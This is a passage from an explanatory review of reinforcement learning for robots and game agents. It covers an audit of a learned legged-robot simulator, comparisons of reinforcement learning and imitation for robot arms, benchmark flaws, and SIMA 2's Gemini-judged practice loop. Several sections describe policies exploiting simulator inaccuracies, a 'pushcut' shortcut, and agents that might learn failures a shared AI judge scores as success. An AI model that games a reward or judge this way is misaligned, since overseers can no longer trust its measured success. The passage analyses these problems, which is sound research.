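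PPO then trains a policy on the network's predictions, which run for 100 steps or more at a time. Li and colleagues ran the resulting policies on a real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They warn that a policy can exploit the model's inaccuracies, and that long runs of predictions make this worse. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), trains a policy from recorded data alone. It uses five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, to discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable.

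### The ANYmal audit

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) is an independent researcher's detailed check of this system, done mostly on a 2017 laptop. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs matched those of the released code exactly. He then trained new copies on the original team's released recording, which contains 200 seconds of simulated walking on flat ground without a fall, with one gait and about twenty different speed commands.

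On held-out parts of the recording, the original training method worked as claimed. In all ten episodes, the copies trained on their own predictions were more accurate after 368 steps (7.4 seconds) than those trained with teacher forcing. Over two seconds, their predicted joint angles were off by an average of 3.4 degrees, compared with 7.0 for teacher forcing. Teacher forcing was slightly better at predicting one step ahead, so a developer who checked only the next step would have picked the wrong method.

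Singh then trained policies inside the simulators and tested them on a robot model he had built in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine. The original team's walking policy fell in only one of 80 episodes, so it was possible to pass the test. A policy trained in the team's released simulator fell in 10% of episodes, while policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80.

Inside the rebuilt simulators, those same policies had imagined returns between 3.8 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for the policy that walked, although the disagreement penalty, which the three rebuilt simulators lacked, may explain part of the difference. At most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in a fall. The simulators had no examples of falling to learn from, and when Singh gave them the true lead-up to a real fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases.

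The policies' imagined states and actions were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original team's policy. Adding the disagreement penalty didn't fix the problem. In a rebuilt simulator with five predictors, one policy stood still and another fell every time.

More data helped prediction but not walking. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including clumsy and random movement, and trained new simulators on them. He compared them with the released simulator by their prediction errors, and by running the original team's policy inside each one to see whether it still walked:

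| Simulator | Error, 1 step | Error, 8 steps | Error, 100 steps | Error, 368 steps | Imagined falls of the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New, trained for longer | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The new simulator was more accurate up to 100 steps, but a policy that almost never fell in MuJoCo often fell inside it. Policies trained in a version of the simulator that had less training learned to end the imagined episode almost at once, because the disagreement penalty exceeded any reward they could get from walking. Singh attributes part of this to his own mistakes. He scaled the measurements differently from the original team and trained on only a tenth to a fifth of the data.

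In a final experiment, he avoided these mistakes by giving 18 copies of the released simulator brief extra training on MuJoCo data, which changed them only slightly. All 18 predicted MuJoCo's physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause this failure. Running the trusted policy inside each copy was a much better way to rank the copies than measuring their short-range accuracy. However, this check needs a policy that already walks, and it may only measure how far a copy has moved from the released simulator.

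Singh first ranked the simulators by the reward that their policies earned in MuJoCo. Two badly damaged simulators came third and fourth out of nine, because their policies stood still and never fell. He then replaced the reward with a score for how well a policy follows the speed command. Standing still scores 0.07 on this measure, and the original team's policy scores 0.94.

The audit doesn't contradict the hardware results of Li and colleagues, who report pretraining on 6 million steps, about 750 times as much data as the copies trained on the recording had. The audit used no real robot and trained policies for only 500 updates. Its planned main tests, which compared how well different accuracy measures predict walking, were inconclusive. The falls are still a clear counterexample to the idea that a simulator is ready to be used for training policies once it predicts held-out recordings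 well.

### Why accuracy on recordings doesn't stop an optimiser

A prediction test averages a simulator's errors over situations that the policy did not choose, but training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, so it also favours behaviours whose return the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn exactly 10 on the real robot, and the simulator's estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 13.2. The policy with that estimate will still earn only 10 on the real robot, about 3.2 less than predicted, and searching over more policies makes this gap larger.

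The errors are usually also larger where the data are thin. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give a bound that shows why this matters. Let $V_\pi(M)$ be a policy's expected return in the real world $M$ and $V_\pi(\widehat{M})$ its expected return in the learned simulator. Under some smoothness assumptions,

$$\max_\pi \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right| \;\le\; \gamma L\,\kappa \times (\text{average one-step error on the data})$$

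where $L$ limits how sharply the value changes from one state to a nearby one. The coverage constant $\kappa$ has to be large enough that no policy visits any situation more than $\kappa$ times as often as the data do. If a policy spends 10% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, $\kappa$ is at least 100, and a tiny average error can hide a large gap in return. The ANYmal recording contains no falls at all, while a bad policy falls often. No finite $\kappa$ covers that case, so the bound guarantees nothing, however accurate the simulator is on the recording.

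### Training the simulator against its exploiter

Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator by its worst error about any policy's return, instead of its average prediction error:

$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\,\max_\pi \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right|$$

This is a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose return the simulator misjudges most, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that error. Solving the game directly would take a great deal of computation because there are so many possible policies. The paper therefore turns the first player's task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent acts in the real environment and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. The paper proves that the gap in the formula is at most $\gamma L$ times the highest return available in this problem.

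The method repeats three steps. A network called a critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, which provides an estimate of the simulator's error. A data-collecting policy then goes where the estimated error is high, and the simulator trains on the data collected there. This closely resembles the curiosity bonuses in the maze experiments, except that the aim is to make the simulator more accurate rather than to find a goal.

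It may also share their noisy-TV problem. In theory, static doesn't matter in the game unless it affects the return. But the critic compares individual transitions, so if the simulator can't reproduce the static, the data-collecting policy has an incentive to keep watching it. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that when a critic replaces the policy player, the method no longer focuses on errors that matter to a policy.

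The first experiments tested prediction in five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples of difficult situations such as ground contact and joints hitting their limits. In those situations, a simulator trained in the standard way had 1.55 to 2.20 times the error of the new method. The new method also had a lower average error in four of the tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, the standard simulator had a lower average error (0.055 compared with 0.076) but a higher error in the difficult situations (0.178 compared with 0.081). However, the standard simulator trained only on the initial data, while the new method could collect more data where its predictions were wrong, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

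The second test is closer to the ANYmal audit. Each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the real environment, itself a physics simulation. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside the learned simulator and tested it in the real environment. With the new method, the policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum, and controlling a two-jointed arm. Policies trained in a standard simulator, which had learned from the data of an agent seeking the task's reward, failed on three of the four. The methods differed in both training objective and data collection, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

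None of the four tasks involves walking. The method also has to collect new data where the simulator is wrong, so it can't correct a simulator using only a fixed recording. Applying it to ANYmal would mean rewarding a policy for finding falls that the simulator fails to predict, either in a physics engine or on a robot sturdy enough to withstand them.

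## Robot arms: reinforcement learning against imitation

The walking policies learned by trial and error from the start. That rarely works for a robot arm that has to follow instructions, because random movements almost never put the right object in the right place. Developers therefore usually start by training a vision-language-action model (VLA) on recorded demonstrations. Several groups have then trained such models further with reinforcement learning in simulation, and two of them compared this with further imitation learning.

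### Demonstrations first, then practice

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from OpenVLA, whose core is a language model with seven billion parameters. Each action is a list of numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it. OpenVLA splits the range of each number into 256 bins and picks a bin the way a language model picks the next word. During imitation, it receives an image and an instruction from a demonstration and learns to give a high probability to the bins that match the recorded action. It never acts at this stage, so it can't learn from its own mistakes.

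Because the model outputs probabilities, it can try different movements by sampling. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) uses this to improve OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs several actions at a time. The policy makes a group of attempts, called roll-outs, at the same task from the same starting scene. In each attempt, the arm carries out a few actions, the simulator returns a new image, and the policy chooses again until it completes the task or runs out of time. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

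The policy update then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, every action in that attempt gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so actions in the successful attempts get a weight of 1.73 and those in the failed ones −0.58. A clumsy movement in a successful attempt gets the same positive weight as a good one, and only the average over many attempts tells them apart. The policy is adjusted to increase

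$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of actions in the attempt and $\rho_{i,t}$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping keeps each update small. If an action in a successful attempt had a probability of 10%, the policy gains nothing by raising it above 12.8%. This method, GRPO, was developed for language models.

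If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues discarded such groups and kept collecting new ones until they had enough with mixed results. They also raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and made the policy's choice of actions more random. Each of the three changes improved success by 10–15% on a set of long tasks. Li and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour because it might limit exploration, although OpenAI's Minecraft agent had needed it.

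Liu and colleagues used PPO instead, with a small critic attached to the same network. Their reward gives the policy a little more guidance, with 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. PPO did better than GRPO in their tests, but the two groups set up GRPO differently, so this doesn't settle which method is better for VLAs.

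### Visual, semantic and execution changes

Liu and colleagues built their test in ManiSkill, a robot simulator that runs on graphics cards. A simulated arm has to pick up an object and put it on a plate. In training, there are 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, and the positions of the object and plate vary within a rectangle. The tests then introduce things that the policy has not met:

- Visual changes include new tables and textures or noise laid over the image.
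- Semantic changes include new objects, new receptacles and new wordings, and tasks where the arm has to choose between two objects.
- Execution changes include positions outside the rectangle, a new starting pose for the arm, and an object that jumps to another place at the fifth step.

A motion-planning program supplied the demonstrations for imitation. Liu and colleagues trained on sets ranging from a few hundred to 64,000 of them. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so they compared that model with the one trained by PPO, which had started from OpenVLA and just 140 demonstrations. Averaging their results within each category gives:

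| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Share of familiar-condition success kept by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – |
| Visual changes (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 82% and 82% |
| Semantic changes (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 69% and 78% |
| Execution changes (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 51% and 83% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a lot with execution, noticeably with semantics and not with vision. That is true of the share of its success under familiar conditions that each policy kept on the harder tests. But the policy trained by reinforcement learning had a higher absolute success rate on all 15 tests. It also did 16 points better under familiar conditions, where Liu and colleagues call the two policies comparable. Some of its lead on the harder tests therefore comes from being better at the basic task.

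This can't explain the gap in execution. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the imitator succeeded 34% of the time and the policy trained with reinforcement learning 80%. When the object moved suddenly, the figures were 29% and 75%. In the recorded examples, the imitator carried on despite a failed grasp or a moved object, while the reinforcement learning policy recovered. Liu and colleagues think the imitator carried on because the demonstrations contained no such cases. During training, the reinforcement learning policy's paths also covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the planner's.

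A planner's demonstrations are probably more uniform than a person's, and demonstrations that included recoveries might have closed some of the gap. The study also covers only one kind of task, and only in simulation.

### Practice after a single demonstration

Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test for VLAs. It has four commonly used suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a bowl identified by its location, such as the one next to the ramekin. In the Object suite, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite has different tasks in the same scene, and the Long suite has tasks with more steps. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and the standard test runs the task from 50 starting scenes.

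With all 50 demonstrations per task, imitation alone averaged 91.0%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.1%. With one demonstration per task, reinforcement learning raised the average from 48.9% to 96.9%, and the score on the Long suite from 17.3% to 91.7%. A single demonstration followed by practice was thus better than imitation of all 50, but the policy had practised the same tasks it was tested on.

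Li and colleagues tested transfer to other tasks by holding out one task from a suite and training on the other nine. They started from the model trained on one demonstration per task, then continued with either imitation of 450 further demonstrations or reinforcement learning in 450 scenes. Both methods exceeded 90% success on the nine training tasks. On the three held-out Goal tasks, further imitation reduced success to zero, while reinforcement learning improved it by 5–15%. On one held-out Spatial task, reinforcement learning raised success from 43.3% to 71.8%, while imitation lowered it by 10%. Imitation improved on the starting model in only one of the nine held-out tasks, raising success from 57.8% to 74.6%.

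The starting model seems to have had one demonstration of every task, including the held-out one, which would explain why it began at 43% or 58%. If so, the experiment partly measures forgetting. It is good evidence that practice on nine tasks harms performance on a tenth less than imitation does, but weaker evidence that practice teaches entirely new tasks.

The policies also learned movements that weren't in the demonstrations. In one task from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead, a behaviour that Li and colleagues call "pushcut". Pushing earns the same reward, so a designer who wants the can lifted has to make lifting a condition of the reward. Pushing would count as simulator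 exploitation if the can wouldn't slide the same way on a real table.

Training in simulation also improved results on real arms. Across four tasks with 50 trials each, the average success rate was 17.5% after imitation and 38.5% after reinforcement learning, without any real demonstrations. The success rate for picking up a bottle rose from 0% to 14%.

### The need for a competent start

Reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward needs occasional successes to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this on five RoboTwin tasks:

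| Demonstrations per task | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

On the task of picking up two bottles, the model trained on 100 demonstrations started with a success rate of 1.2% and reached only 4.3%, while the one trained on 1,000 started at 29.7% and reached 68.3%. The starting rate matters so much because it affects how many groups of attempts contain both a success and a failure. With eight attempts per group, only 9% of groups would contain both at a success rate of 1.2%, compared with 94% at 29.7%.

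Li and colleagues suggest that gains are negligible when the starting success rate is below 5%. Only one of the five tasks, the two-bottle task, started between 0% and 5%, so the threshold is a rough guess. The threshold probably also depends on the reward. In Liu and colleagues' test, the original OpenVLA performed poorly at first but eventually reached about the same return as the version trained on 140 demonstrations, though it needed roughly twice as many steps. The small reward for grasping may have helped the original model get started.

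### When the objects move

A score of 99% on LIBERO is weak evidence of how well a model would do in other scenes, because the test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference in the Object suite. In six of the ten tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 test scenes, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All these positions are within 5 mm of a position in the training demonstrations.

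Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scenes more, varying the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three VLAs trained by imitation that score above 90% on standard LIBERO. When objects moved or the task changed, success fell to nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on Goal tasks with moved objects.

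A model told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in the bottle's place. When the bottle was removed, the model closed its gripper on empty air. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised sequences of actions.

However, the released code for LIBERO-PRO contained an error, which its maintainers have acknowledged. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the code gave the policy the original instruction even when the test required a different task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The tests of reworded instructions had the same problem, so they did not test rewording at all. Chen and colleagues corrected the code and tested two imitation-trained models, with these average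 success rates over the four suites:

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Object's appearance | 87% | 77% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 27% | 1% |
| Different task | 26% | 20% |

After the correction, the objection about instructions therefore no longer applies, but the collapse remains. The changed tasks are also possible. In the Object suite, a simple program that knew the objects' positions completed 90 of 100, while π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time.

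Chen and colleagues also examined π0.5's behavior in 381 altered episodes. It carried out the original task in 52% of them and another task from its training in 15%. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27%. So the model does use the instruction, but mostly to choose among movements it learned in training. It also uses the camera. When the target moved by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. But when the target traded places with another object, and that object also moved 10 cm from the target's usual place, the arm followed the wrong object in all nine trials.

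This follows from the training data. If the salad dressing is always in the same place, "go to the salad dressing" and "go to that place" fit the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success with swapped positions and changed tasks was still at least 34 points below normal when training used all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them.

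Demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements do help. Chen and colleagues made some by mirroring and shifting the LIBERO scenes, and trained on matching pairs. The success rate with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. A real arm trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the 400 demonstrations were spread over four layouts, again with matching pairs, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

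Training on LIBERO-PRO's own tasks can also raise a model's score. *HarnessPAI* (2026) did this with π0.5, using different random seeds for training and testing, and success rose from 34.9% to 73.7%. A score obtained this way is not evidence that the model can handle kinds of change it didn't see in training.

### Newer models and stray text

LIBERO-Plus makes 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to the layout, camera, arm's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Some newer models do fairly well on it. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 79.5% without training on the altered tasks and 82.3% with it. *TBD-VLA* (2026) reports 83.5% and attributes much of the model's robustness to large-scale pre-training, which raised success by 58 points when the camera was changed.

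These results are consistent with those from LIBERO-PRO. A new camera angle or a darker room makes the scene harder to recognise, but a familiar movement usually still works, whereas swapped objects require a different one. A model could therefore do well on most of LIBERO-Plus even if it only repeats movements it learned in training.

Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of LIBERO-Plus instructions end with leftover settings from the program that generated the scene, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the scores of two small models, SmolVLA and a version of it trained on LIBERO-Plus, by 18 to 52 points depending on the suite. The scores of eight other models changed by at most 8.2 points. So a low SmolVLA score on LIBERO-Plus may have little to do with the scene.

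### How often the policy looks

Most VLAs predict a sequence of actions and carry out many of them before looking again. Ide and colleagues tested how much this matters by moving the target in the Object suite by 4–12 cm. They kept only the placements where another model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time, so that they knew the task was feasible. They then ran five models with their default number of actions between observations and again with ten:

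| Model | Default number | Standard, default | Moved target, default | Standard, ten actions | Moved target, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 50 | 70.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 74.8% | 13.3% | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus | 50 | 87.2% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 30 | 99.0% | 22.3% | 97.8% | 22.1% |

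Fifty actions take 2.5 seconds, so much of what looked like memorisation in π0.5 was the arm moving for that long without a new observation. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that π0.5 could follow a target that had moved 10 cm but chose the wrong object when two had swapped places. X-VLA, however, did no better when it observed the scene more often.

The number of actions between observations also changes which model seems better. On the standard test, X-VLA leads π0.5 by 13 points with the default settings, and the two are level with ten actions between observations. With ten actions and a moved target, π0.5 leads by 67 points. Observing as often as possible isn't always best, since every configuration tested in SimplerEnv, another simulator, did worst with the fewest actions between observations.

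Further imitation training can make a model less flexible without changing its score on the standard test. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on more demonstrations of single tasks. On one task, its success rate stayed at 100% in the standard test but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the target was moved.

### Changes in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene partway through the task, just as the gripper approaches an object, whereas the tests described so far change it before the arm starts moving. The change may move the target or its destination, shift the camera, alter the lighting or colours, add image noise or clutter, or put an obstacle in the way. The benchmark runs each of its 8,000 cases twice, with and without the change. The arm repeats exactly the same actions until the change, so any difference between the two runs comes from the change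 and what follows.

All fourteen policies did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA dropped the least, but only because it had few successes to lose. It succeeded in 26.1% of cases without the change, and the change turned more than half of those successes into failures. The two best policies, MolmoAct2 and π0.5, fell from about 80% to about 66%. Moving objects and disturbing the camera image caused the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the policies took in new observations, and a gap remained at every setting they tried.

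These drops are moderate compared with the near-total failures in LIBERO-PRO. But LIBERO-MAX includes lighting and colour changes, which most policies handle well, and some losses are much larger than its average. X-VLA, for example, lost 52 points when objects moved. The policies also differ in size, training and settings, so the results don't show how much the training method matters.

### Perturbed tests of models trained by practice

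The LIBERO-PRO collapses were all measured on models trained by imitation. To test whether reinforcement learning prevents them, Chen and colleagues gave an imitation-trained π0.5 further training with PPO on the original LIBERO scenes and instructions. Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but the average success rate stayed at about 34% with swapped positions and 18% with changed tasks. This was a single run of 40 rounds of PPO, and longer training might have done more.

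There is good reason to expect this result, however, because if the salad dressing is always in the same place, a policy that goes there earns as much reward as one that looks for the bottle. Reinforcement learning favours looking only if the scenes vary enough that going to the same place fails. In the ManiSkill test, positions varied during training for both methods, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning did much better with positions outside the training range. The 99.1% that Li and colleagues report comes from standard LIBERO, so it can't show which of these two results applies to their model.

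Other results are mixed. *VLA-RFT* (2025) trained a VLA by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator. Success improved by more than 6% when the destination moved or several things moved at once, and by less when only the gripper's starting position changed. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner that directs a VLA with fixed weights. Its success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 19.2% to 66.7% with imitation and then to 72.2% with reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation.

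Policies trained by reinforcement learning can also fail badly. *RobustVLA* (2025) added random errors to the movements of RIPT-VLA, a policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its average success rate on LIBERO was 84.7% with small errors, 48.1% with errors twice as large and 18.8% with errors three times as large. Some tasks may be impossible with errors that large, so the drop isn't evidence of memorisation.

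The jumping-object test in ManiSkill is still the most direct comparison of how the two methods handle changes in the middle of a task. The policy trained by imitation kept 37% of its normal success rate, and the one trained by reinforcement learning kept 79%. Neither had seen an object jump in training. The object jumped at the fifth step, whereas the change in LIBERO-MAX happens only once the gripper is close, so the ManiSkill test probably gave the arm more time to react.

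## SIMA 2: practice in unseen games and generated worlds

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 to follow instructions in 3D video games. Like the models that control robot arms, it learned from recorded demonstrations before it practised. It can practise in a game without a hand-written reward, because Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model, makes up tasks and scores the attempts. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports results from games the agent had not trained on and from worlds that another AI model generated.

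### Training on human play

SIMA 2 is a Gemini model based on a small, fast version called Flash-Lite. It receives images of the game and an instruction, and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, NYU professor Julian Togelius called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

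Most of the training data are recordings of people playing in ten environments: seven commercial games, such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research simulators. Some players described their actions afterwards. In other sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions caused the actions. The recordings contain no reasoning, so the researchers used a larger model, Gemini Pro, to add reasoning and dialogue to a small number of them.

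After learning to imitate this material, the agent trained by online reinforcement learning in the same ten environments. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. The researchers removed tasks that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

In tests from new starting states in these environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players. The automatic tests in commercial games mostly check for text on the screen, such as a pop-up message. In many tasks, the text has to stay there for several seconds, and in some, the agent fails if it takes too many actions after finishing. Like the deliberate stop in Habitat, these rules make it harder to succeed by accident.

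Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on the automatic tests only 3.2% of the time and Gemini Pro 7.0%, although the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. Knowing a lot about games was evidently not enough to play them. The training also lowered the model's scores by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, losses that the SIMA Team calls minor.

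### First attempts in two unseen games

The researchers kept two games, *ASKA* and Minecraft, out of training. *ASKA* is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. For Minecraft, the researchers used 50 tasks from the MineDojo set, each in 15 starting worlds. Programs checked whether the agent had succeeded, using on-screen text in *ASKA* and the game's true state in Minecraft.

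SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of MineDojo task, though not necessarily in every starting world. SIMA 1 completed two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it.

The agent had not played either game before, but Gemini's pretraining data probably included a lot about Minecraft. The researchers included MineDojo partly to find out whether the agent could use that knowledge. Prior knowledge is less of a concern with *ASKA*, which only became available in June 2024, although the data may have included some material about it too. The scores of 3.2% and 7.0% come from the ten training environments, so they don't show how much Gemini's prior knowledge contributed in these two games, compared with the agent's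 training. To find out, one would also have to run Gemini without that training in *ASKA* and MineDojo.

For comparison, the researchers recruited video game players who had never played these two games. They gave the players written instructions on the controls and counted only their first attempts, because people learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19% on 16 MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of a person new to the game, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

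The difference matters because people would probably benefit more from a longer time limit. In the training games, where some tasks allowed only three seconds, people did better when the researchers ignored the limits. The human samples are also small. If each MineDojo task had one attempt, 19% would be 3 successes out of 16, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 46%.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

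Writing a success check for every task in every game takes a lot of work, and some outcomes don't produce any text on the screen. To let SIMA 2 practise without such checks, the researchers connected it to two other Gemini models in a loop:

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The judge watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and on whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
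4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the improved agent collects more.

This is online learning, but the reward is another model's opinion. The paper gives few details of how the scores change the agent's network.

The researchers first tested the loop in *ASKA* without the task setter, using a fixed set of tasks written by people, such as picking up sticks or opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours. It learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

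These results come from the tasks the agent practised, so they don't show how well its new skills transfer to other tasks. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, a score above 50 also doesn't guarantee that the agent usually succeeds. An agent that scores 95 on half its attempts and 10 on the rest averages 52.5. The comparison with people also depends on the judge, because the agent had trained to avoid actions that the judge penalises as unnecessary, while the players may not have known that wandering would lower their scores.

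Next, the researchers added the task setter and told it to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game. It had access to the judge's evaluations, so it could give the agent more practice where the agent was weak. *ASKA*'s crafting menu, for example, is unlike those in the training games, and the agent learned to use it only after focused practice. Avalon's curriculum, by contrast, can only adjust the difficulty of tasks its designers have defined.

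A person tested the resulting agent by instructing it step by step through the game's early technologies. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is the best evidence that the loop teaches real skills, because the game itself determines whether the player has built a shelter. But the result depends on the instructor as well as the agent, and an instructor who knew which agent was playing could have helped one more than the other. The test also doesn't measure how well the agent would choose its own next step.

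### Practice in generated worlds

Genie 3 generates a world from a text description or an image and lets a user or an agent move through it in real time. It is a world model, like those DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 learned, but it can produce many different worlds instead of imitating one game. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes how the first Genie learned from internet videos that didn't record anyone's actions. It inferred a set of possible actions from the changes between frames, and users could then play in 2D worlds it generated. Genie 2 extended this to 3D.

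Such a model predicts images without following a game's written rules. *World Models* (2026) describes an earlier example, GameNGen, which learned to simulate Doom from 900 hours of automated play. When the player fires, the ammunition count on the screen goes down only because the model has learned that it usually does. A ViZDoom scenario can reward an agent for reaching a vest because the program stores the vest's position. A generated world has no such record, so a person or a program has to judge success from the images.

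The SIMA Team first tried SIMA 2 in realistic-looking Genie 3 worlds without further training, and found that it could walk to places people named. They then ran the loop on tasks in urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested the agent on tasks in natural worlds, such as walking to a red mushroom. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks, although it had not practised in the natural worlds.

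The results in the natural worlds show that the agent had not only memorised the urban ones. But Genie 3 generated both kinds of world, and the same judge scored them. If Genie 3 tends to put any object mentioned in the description straight ahead of the starting point, for example, an agent that learned to walk forward would improve in both towns and forests. Testing in held-out buildings in Habitat failed to reveal sliding for the same reason.

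Dreamer 4's test in the real Minecraft was stronger in this respect. A similar test of SIMA 2 could take the agent that practised in Genie 3 and measure its navigation in an ordinary game, with a program checking where it went. An improvement there couldn't come from a quirk of Genie 3 or a mistake by the judge.

### Mistakes that the agent and the judge share

In the full loop, Gemini models propose the tasks, attempt them and judge the results. If all three models mistake a storage hut for a shelter, the task setter can set the task of finding a shelter, the agent can walk to the hut, and the judge can give the attempt a high score. The agent then trains on this attempt as a success. A judge unrelated to Gemini might also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones as the agent.

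Training can also make a judge's errors more common, as happened with the learned simulators of walking robots. Suppose the agent completes 20% of its tasks, and the judge passes 95% of the completed attempts and 10% of the failed ones. The measured success rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.27$$

Almost a third of the attempts the judge passes are failures. If training on them teaches the agent to fail in ways that look more like success, the judge might pass half of its failures. The measured success rate would then be 59%, although the agent still completes only 20% of its tasks. At the judge's original error rates, a measured rate of 59% would mean the agent completes about 58%.

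The SIMA Team doesn't report that this happened, and the skills it describes suggest that much of the improvement was real, but the judge's scores can't show how much. The researchers had people compare pairs of videos and say which attempt was better. They then adjusted the judge's prompt so that its scores agreed with these choices on a small dataset, but they don't report how often the two agreed.

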